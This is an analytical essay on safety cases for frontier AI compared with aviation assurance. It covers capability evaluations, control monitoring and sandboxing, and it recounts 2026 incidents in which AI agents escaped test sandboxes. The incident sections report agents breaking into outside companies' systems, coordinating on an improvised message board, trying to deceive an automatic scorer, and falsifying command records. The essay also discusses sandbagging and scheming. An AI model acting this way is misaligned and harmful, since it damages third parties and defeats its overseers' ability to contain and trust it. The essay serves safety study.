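In 2024, researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and justified the idea by pointing to the method's use in other industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) introduces it as "a method of presenting safety evidence used in six industries in the UK". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that safety cases are "already common" in other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power.

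Aviation is only a partial precedent for safety cases. Drone operators have used them for new kinds of flight, but manufacturers usually get crewed airliners approved by complying with prescribed rules. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Clymer and colleagues model their framework on traditional methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which aircraft engineers use. The developer defines the whole system, including its models, other software and staff, and lists the outcomes the system must not cause. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model. Finally, it divides the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part alone and from several acting together.

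They also recommend setting lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Their example limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment. Buhl and colleagues use a stricter limit in a sketch, where the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim from experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. The developer therefore has to argue from something else, and the simplest option is the model's capabilities.

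### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds, which they expect developers to rely on roughly in sequence as AI becomes more powerful.

| Argument | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The AI cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards |
| Control | The AI cannot cause the harm while certain safeguards are in place |
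| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause the harm, but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge that the AI is safe |

To argue from trustworthiness, a developer tests the AI in many situations and has to show that its good behaviour will continue after release. Rare failures make this difficult. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations would have a 1% chance of including such a case, but a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 of them daily.

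Deference depends on first showing that the AI advisers are trustworthy. Clymer has since described a chain in which people trust one AI system to judge its more capable successor, which then judges the next. Errors could build up. If each judgement were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, all ten judgements in a chain of ten would be right about 90% of the time.

### A template for cyberattacks

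*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents a detailed inability argument. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The paper lays out claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two in a notation similar to Goal Structuring Notation. It also includes "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

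The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limit on that risk, because nobody can yet evaluate one reliably for frontier AI. An airliner's manufacturer, by contrast, has a maximum probability for each grade of failure condition. The argument for the top claim has five steps.

1. The developer separates conventional attacks from novel ones. It can list conventional attacks and test whether the model helps with them. For novel attacks, it promises to monitor the model's use, revise the safety case if a new danger appears, and take the model offline if necessary. One defeater is that the harm may come too quickly for this to work. Another is that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. If anyone can download the model, withdrawing it is no longer possible.

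2. It describes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer concentrates on the easiest harmful attacks, on the theory that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

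3. It chooses proxy tasks, which are test exercises that stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests the discovery of weaknesses and another tests their exploitation.

4. It sets the score at which the model would count as dangerous. To do this, it needs to know how well people with different levels of skill do on the same tasks without the model.

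5. It runs the tests and shows that the model stays below the limit. In some tests the model works alone, and in others people use it as an assistant. Both are useful, because a skilled attacker could build an automated agent that is more dangerous than the same model in a chat window.

Suppose that non-experts with only an internet search solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts with the model solve 15%, the result supports the claim. If they solve 45%, the claim fails because the model has raised them above the apprentices.

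This argument depends mostly on the tasks used to test the model, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model performs badly on. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater and suggest outside review. They also doubt that volunteers in an experiment behave like real attackers, who have different motives and constraints.

The reasoning in step 2 is also questionable because it assumes that attacks that are hard for people are hard for the model. A model may fail at something an apprentice finds easy and do well at something only an expert can do.

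When an attacker can keep trying, a model's failure in tests is also fairly weak evidence that it can't do harm. If a model failed all 40 independent tasks in a test, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

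Engineers can calculate from a drone's weight and speed whether it could break through a roof, but there is no way to calculate from a language model's size which attacks it could carry out. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover such capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. An inability argument therefore assumes that testing revealed everything the model could do.

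Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do because they lack skill or don't try hard enough. A model often does much better with a well-written prompt, a web browser, or scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Testers can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving these methods until further work brings little gain.

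Even then, someone may find a better technique after release, and a government's hackers may have private data for fine-tuning. The usual remedy is a safety margin. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and the developer has to write a new safety case when the year ends. But the developer has to estimate that margin by extrapolating from past progress, whereas the margin in Auto GCAS comes from known physics.

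The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions is a partial check, because it should then have trouble hiding that it can produce them. The check can fail if the examples are poor, or if the model would succeed by a method the testers did not think of. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024. Aircraft engineers have to ask whether a test covered the right conditions, but they don't have to consider whether the autopilot underperformed on purpose.

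Goemans and colleagues leave some claims as assumptions, including that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important ways to miss a capability. They describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. The list of hazards eventually stops growing during requirements validation in aviation, but it may never do so for a general-purpose model.

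### Models that outgrew the argument

In cybersecurity, the inability argument soon failed for the most capable models. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed the Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. Success in a simulation does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company, but the inability argument depends on the model failing. A developer could hardly claim that a model with this ability would be of no use to a technical non-expert.

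OpenAI reached a similar point under its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026), about seven months after it first treated a model as High.

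A developer can no longer use the inability argument once it cannot show that its model falls below the limit, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. Anthropic anticipated this in 2024. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* considers a model that might be able to sandbag its tests or undermine monitoring, and concludes that the developer could not make a simple case based on lack of capability.

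Developers lose the inability argument for one kind of harm at a time. A model that can attack networks may still be unable to help someone build a particular weapon, and tests may still show that less capable models can't attack networks. But every new model needs a new assessment, and so does an old model with much better scaffolding.

### What developers argue instead

OpenAI's August announcement emphasises monitoring, containment and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). These support what Clymer and colleagues call control and trustworthiness arguments.

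Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, saying it wanted more evidence of alignment first. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. In September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applies safety cases to training as well as release.

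Evidence of good behaviour also has gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The response was sensible, but the failures mean that the original tests could not have supported a sound argument that the model was trustworthy.

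Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main commitment on catastrophic risks, in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy relies heavily on published risk reports, which set out the evidence on how much danger a company's AI poses, including evidence that counts against the company. Anthropic's first report under the policy is 104 pages long and covers several catastrophic risks. It informs decisions about releasing models, but no finding automatically stops a release. The report covers only the risks that Anthropic chose to include, so a reader can't assume that the company examined the others and found them small.

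*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a February 2026 Semafor article, reports that the new version also dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. An aviation authority does not weaken its rules because another manufacturer is about to deliver a similar aircraft.

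Risk reports and safety cases overlap in practice. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman describes a report on a model already in use. For each way the model might cause harm, his team combined the evidence into an argument about whether the risk was low. The team had worked on safety cases for more than two years, partly by writing them for hypothetical models. Bowman says that having to work with the security and evidence that actually existed changed the team's focus "quite dramatically", in a useful way.

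### Justification after the fact

Some specialists in traditional safety engineering think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases, examine the papers by Clymer, Buhl and Goemans, among others. The York researchers accept that frontier AI is safety-critical in some uses and that safety cases could help. But they argue that the success of safety cases in other industries is a reason to use them for AI only if the techniques behind that success are used too.

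Their main objection is to when AI developers make the safety case. In traditional practice, engineers start it at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk. AI developers, in these papers, mostly take a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, with tests such as firing birds into an engine being only one step.

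The criticism applies fairly well to the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues wrote it for release decisions and left the overall search for hazards out of its scope. They do suggest that developers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, Leveson's method, to check that they have covered every major area of risk, and they say that earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, also need assurance. But a developer could fill in the rest of the template without using that method or assuring those earlier decisions. This is a serious omission, because the Nimrod's safety case failed in its hazard analysis.

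Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template for resting its claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. An argument is needed because a monitoring plan shows that the developer would be watching for an attack, not that it would stop one in time. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. Haddon-Cave had wanted risk cases to replace safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected the idea.

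Their alternative starts with particular hazards. One of their examples is a model that could help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The capability comes partly from the training data, which is too large for the developer to remove all the relevant material. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the safety case records each step.

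This would give a reviewer more to check than a test score, but it does not solve the measurement problem. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from traditional engineering to struggle with frontier AI, and note that the field has no agreed standards from which a developer could derive safety requirements. Their safety case is an illustration, and nobody has yet used it to approve a model.

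Supporters of AI safety cases had answered some of these points before the York paper appeared. *Safety Cases*, a 2025 paper from the Institute by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe, and treats much of the methodology as an open question. Feakins and colleagues credit it with discussing steps during development, but consider the discussion too brief. They also object to a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

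The Institute has also used safety cases to guide research well before release. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explains that the Institute's alignment team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems. Researchers can then work on these in parallel, using mathematical proofs for some and experiments for others. The result is a research plan, whereas a safety case under the York model records how a company built a particular system.

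### Greenblatt's doubts

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases for the AI systems that most need them, those that outperform the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. If a company builds such a system within four years, he thinks there is a less than 20% chance that it will also make a "high-assurance" safety case. By this he means a thorough argument that the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is very low, for example no more than 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

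Greenblatt sees two main obstacles. The company would have to protect the model against the most capable government hackers, which few people expect it to manage in that time. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well until it has a good opportunity not to. He thinks that even very favourable evidence might reduce his estimate of the chance of scheming only to about 3%. Further evidence or safeguards would then have to cut the risk by a factor of 12 to reach 0.25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but anyone who disagrees would have to say what evidence could bring the risk down that far.

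Clymer is more optimistic. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of researchers' views, he says that careful work over a couple of years could justify more than 90% confidence that a superhuman system is safe. But he does not expect high assurance against extinction-level threats for at least five years. Even 90% confidence would leave a risk of up to 10%, 40 times Greenblatt's limit.

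In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt also argues that researchers who set out to show that a model is safe will judge the evidence less well. Leveson made the same objection to safety cases in traditional industries. Greenblatt thinks the problem is worse in AI because the company would probably go ahead even without a good case, and would want the case to make it look as good as possible.

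He prefers risk reports that present the strongest evidence on both sides. Ideally, independent experts would write them, with the same access to information as employees. At a minimum, outsiders should review each report and check what the company has removed from the public version. He acknowledges that a company could play down its problems in a risk report too.

Greenblatt acknowledges that a switch from safety cases to risk reports may suggest that developers can proceed unless someone finds proof of danger. That would be a poor rule when evidence is scarce and the developer controls most of it. He agrees that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and he doubts that pointing out their faults would be enough to stop a developer. He would still have developers say openly when they can no longer make a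 strong argument for safety, and he suggests including a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

Events in 2026 partly support him. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause but kept its commitment to publish risk reports. OpenAI did pause some of its training, which shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay. But it did so after its agents had broken into another company's systems in July, not because a reviewer had rejected a safety case.

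Clymer disagrees with Greenblatt about how safety cases affect researchers. He says that thinking about them improved his own understanding by making him consider failures too rare to appear in tests, such as a model that very occasionally turns against people and then persuades other copies of itself to do the same. He concluded that developers might need a variety of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way, much as aircraft designers look for independent channels. But he agrees that companies should concentrate on risk reports in the near term, because safety cases take more work and he thinks American politicians would see them as a heavy restriction on AI development.

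## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can run commands and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do, so it relied on the test environment to keep them away from other people's computers. That environment was in effect the agents' operating domain, so the incident is evidence about whether a developer can keep a general-purpose agent inside one.

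OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, each published a detailed account on 26 August. OpenAI's is a technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the findings of three outside researchers, one of them from Redwood Research.

### The task and the assumed boundary

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software. Each is a capture-the-flag challenge in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden flag by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. METR reports that the instructions clearly ruled out getting the flag any other way.

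Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. OpenAI also intended to keep the agents apart from one another. But the agents needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them all use a shared server that supplied them. That server could fetch files from outside and store data that other agents could read, so both kinds of isolation had the same weak point. Aircraft engineers look for this kind of common cause in channels that are supposed to be independent.

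Some of the exercises may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of them (22%) in OpenAI's tests. These made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on a message board they improvised on the package server. Agents that could not solve their exercise kept working, often for days, and many began looking for a way to cheat.

### Two months of warnings

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
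| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
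| 4–6 July | The agents' activity overloads the server; responders find that agents have administrator access, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems |
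| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack almost by accident. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The alert of 19 July concerned different activity, which had not contributed to the attack. It came 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the package server.

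OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. When it rebuilt the server in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board, which other staff had already seen, mattered.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account belonging to a customer of a second company, and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

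METR estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with reduced safeguards.

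### Anthropic's evaluation breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 runs a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations in all.

These models did not have to break out of anything. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an evaluation partner had left the connection open. The three models involved behaved differently:

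- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

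The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Faults in the set-up and in the models

Both set-ups had serious faults. OpenAI gave isolated agents a shared server and set them exercises that may have had no solution. Anthropic told its models something false about their surroundings and did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

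A better set-up would probably have prevented the breaches, but that doesn't settle whether the models behaved acceptably. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, that their targets were simulated. Anthropic has since changed its mind, and says in a later assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

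Anthropic had by then rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The research model continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop, which had seemed encouraging in July, may have been luck. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real situations.

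OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching an answer by a forbidden route, and that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. METR adds that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions of its commercial products. This result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. A hundredfold reduction also may not be enough with this many agents. If it applied directly to the 700 agents in the attack, seven would remain, and only one agent had started the main message board.

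### Where the reports disagree

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many could already work out their flags, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so these agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

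The number of impossible exercises is also uncertain. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 22% of the exercises, while METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% cannot be solved using the intended flaw. Both figures could be right if models solved some of the latter group in another way.

The most important disagreement is about whether the records of agents' actions are reliable. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate these records, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found false command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small tests and easy to spot, and the two organisations may be describing different records. Still, crash investigators do not normally have to consider whether the autopilot altered the flight recorder, as investigators of these agents do.

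### The aftermath compared with aviation's

Aviation law requires people to report dangerous events even if nobody is hurt. In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 gives pilots, engineers, controllers and others 72 hours to report events that may pose a significant risk. A similar rule for AI would probably have covered the internet access in May and the compromised server in early July. An outside authority could then have asked questions before the tests resumed.

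OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to inform the public and how much to say. Both acted quickly. OpenAI disclosed the incident the day after it made the connection, and Anthropic took six days. But a reporting duty would not have revealed Anthropic's January incident earlier, because nobody had noticed it.

Aviation also has a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run in the United States since 1976. NASA removes names from reports by pilots and others, and the FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. AI companies do not appear to have a comparable shared system. An employee who saw the message board in May could warn colleagues, but had no established way to alert other developers anonymously.

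The NTSB can investigate an aircraft crash without the manufacturer's invitation. It is independent of the FAA and can compel people to hand over evidence. Manufacturers contribute technical expertise, but the NTSB decides what to examine and writes the findings.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. This scope excluded the causes in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. METR's researchers spent six days on site and could not run the main model involved. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

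METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It says it stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about this. However, METR published within about six weeks of the breach, while the final report on the Ethiopian Airlines crash took more than three years.

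Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

Once an aviation authority knows of an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct it on every affected aircraft. The AI companies made their own corrections. OpenAI reported the software flaws to the maker of the package server and redesigned its test environments. Anthropic has partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it asked them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, check the sandbox before every evaluation, state what is out of bounds and monitor the agents in real time. These measures address the known causes well, but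 another developer with the same weaknesses does not have to adopt them.

An authority can also ground a fleet, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. OpenAI and Anthropic imposed their own pauses:

- OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a separate measure. In August, OpenAI said that many other workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.
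- Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found that Claude might have reached the internet. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training and both its internal and external cyber evaluations.
- In September OpenAI announced another pause, this time covering training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

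Some of these pauses came faster than the grounding of the 737 MAX, which the FAA ordered more than four months after the first crash. But each company decided when it was safe to resume. OpenAI had already misjudged this once. It paused some evaluations after the server compromise in early July, then restarted them days before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Declaring a boundary and enforcing one

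Anthropic now advises evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may be false. The change is sensible, but OpenAI's agents had a clear instruction about which flaw to use and still looked for ways around it. Developers therefore need boundaries that hold even when an agent ignores its instructions.

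A drone's top speed limits how far it can stray, but a sandbox depends on the software around it. OpenAI was testing the agents for their ability to find flaws in software, and the rebuilt package server kept them off the internet for less than two days. A more capable agent may also escape a sandbox that held an earlier one, so evidence that a sandbox works can become outdated with each new model.

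Monitoring can add another layer of protection if someone acts on the alerts in time. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert, and in that time the agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic found that a similar monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour. Both companies ran these checks when they already knew what to look for.

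These cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for AI agents in general, because they came from cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards, in which the models had instructions to attack something. The 700 agents at OpenAI were also not independent trials, since they shared a message board and recruited one another. Anthropic's searches show how easily a company can miss an incident, and other developers may have had breaches they have not found or disclosed.

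The incidents do not show that containment is impossible. Anthropic says that in recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found no case in which a model broke out of the company's sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. However, it relied on automated monitors to look for such cases, and it found configuration errors that models had used.

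## Which parts of the method carry over to general-purpose AI

Each approval in the earlier sections depended on particular features of the aircraft, its task or the institutions around it. The table compares aircraft with general-purpose AI on seven of these features.

| What the aviation case relied on | Example | Does general-purpose AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stated function | Altitude hold keeps an aircraft at one height | No. Users choose the tasks |
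| A bounded operating domain | A drone stays inside its mapped area | Rarely. A model accepts almost any text, and an agent may reach the open internet |
| Countable exposure | Flight hours, people per square kilometre | In part. A developer can count conversations, but the possible harm differs enormously from one to the next |
| A checkable property | The distance between the estimated and true position of a runway | For some tasks, such as code that must pass a test, but not for harm in general |
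| A frozen design | The landing network's weights stay fixed after testing | For one version at a time. Prompts, tools and scaffolding can still change |
| A known safe action | An F-16 rolls upright and pulls up | Sometimes. Stopping a model may be too late, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
| An independent authority | The FAA can refuse a certificate | Not in the same sense. No authority has to approve a model before release |

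General-purpose AI does not fully have any of the seven features. An aviation project can sometimes manage without one if another makes up for it. The X-62A's engineers retrained its AI agents every day, so the design was not fixed, but they knew which action was safe and had monitors that could trigger it. The developer of a general-purpose model has fewer ways to compensate because several features are missing at once.

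### Learning and generality

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that two properties of general-purpose models make the first seven of the eight steps difficult. A model learns its behaviour, so nobody knows in detail how it will work in a given case, which makes it hard to specify the system (step 6) and verify it (step 7). A general-purpose model is also meant to be a component of many different applications, so its developer has trouble describing the environment, setting the system requirements, analysing the hazards, and writing and validating the safety requirements (steps 1 to 5). They conclude that the application developers have to do these five steps.

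The work on learned vision suggests that generality is a more serious obstacle than the inability to trace a model's answers to lines of code. Engineers cannot trace a runway-finding network's answers that way either, but they can say what the network must do, list the hazards and measure its error. Without steps 1 to 5, an evaluator has no agreed standard for judging a general-purpose model.

This is also why it matters that the FAA certifies aircraft, and never software alone. Bloomfield and Rushby compare general software quality to the quality of the metal in a component. Good metal is necessary, but it doesn't make an aircraft safe. They find that much of the discussion about assuring AI is about this general kind of quality.

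They also doubt that existing tests are strong enough, saying that random testing and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, give "very low confidence". In the AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024, the usual remedy for a problem was to adjust the model itself, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". An aircraft engineer would add a separate safeguard. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved some way in that direction by using monitoring and containment.

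Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend taking a set of representative AI applications through all eight steps of the traditional process. They also discuss a technique from the nuclear industry, in which designers choose worst-case events, such as the largest credible tsunami, and show that the plant can withstand them. If the chosen events are the worst, the designers do not have to analyse every smaller one. But Bloomfield and Rushby say it may be difficult to list enough kinds of event for AI.

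### Rapid change

Under aviation standards, developers work through fixed phases and produce documents at each one. Machine-learning teams instead train a model, test it, change the data and train it again. Christensen and colleagues cite a survey that calls this mismatch a central obstacle to using AI in aviation.

The mismatch between how long assurance takes and how fast the technology changes is greater for general-purpose models. Reliable Robotics expects approval of its first autopilot about six years after agreement on its certification basis, whereas OpenAI's models went from the High level of cyber capability to the Critical level in about seven months. By the time a six-year safety case was complete, few people would still be using the model it described.

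*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on the decision to put a system into service and looked less closely at later updates. Users may also adapt a general-purpose AI model after its release.

Rapid change is a problem mainly when the evidence is about the model itself. An AI developer could in principle rely on a fixed guard, as the X-62A's engineers did, but only if the guard still works against a more capable model. OpenAI's package server did not meet that condition.

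### Attackers

The failure rates in an aircraft's safety assessment mostly describe unintended faults, so they are of little use for predicting failures that someone causes deliberately. Suppose one wording in 10 million makes a model give dangerous instructions. If users came across wordings at random, a service with a million requests a day would give such instructions about once every ten days. But an attacker could use a program to search for such a wording and publish it, and then anyone could cause the failure at will.

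Aviation has to deal with attackers, including people who jam satellite navigation. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that AI developers treat safety and security together. They borrow from the nuclear industry, where designers define the attackers a plant must be able to resist. Designers then know what to defend against, but they still don't have a failure rate. Developers of AI agents may also have to count the agent itself as a possible attacker, as the 2026 incidents showed.

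### Failures that happen together

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one copy will often defeat the others. Aircraft of one type share their software too, but the two 737 MAX crashes were more than four months apart. Copies of a popular model serve millions of people at once, so a shared fault could affect many of them within hours.

Developers can use a second model to check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found shared mistakes even in programs that people had written separately. McDermid and colleagues expect two models trained on the same data to have similar limitations. They also warn that a safeguard made by fine-tuning the model it checks could share any of that model's limitations.

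How much a checker helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the model's. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, and a checker misses one harmful answer in 100. If the errors are independent, a harmful answer gets through once in 100,000 requests. If the checker shares the model's blind spots and misses half of the harmful answers, one gets through every 2,000 requests, which is 50 times as often.

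Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable, but they say it is very difficult to show by how much. This is a particular problem for deference, Clymer and colleagues' term for relying on AI advisers to judge whether another AI is safe. McDermid and colleagues consider deference the argument most prone to shared failures, especially if a model learns to game its evaluation.

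### The danger of empty ritual

Some people in AI safety expect most practices borrowed from aviation to become empty rituals. A checklist works in a cockpit because people understand flying well enough to know what belongs on it. If an AI company copies the checklist without that understanding, its staff will find the steps slow and unhelpful, and will learn to sign them off without thinking. They may then get used to breaking safety rules because nothing bad happens when they do, which is known as the normalisation of deviance. The Nimrod safety case shows that safety work can become an empty ritual in aviation too.

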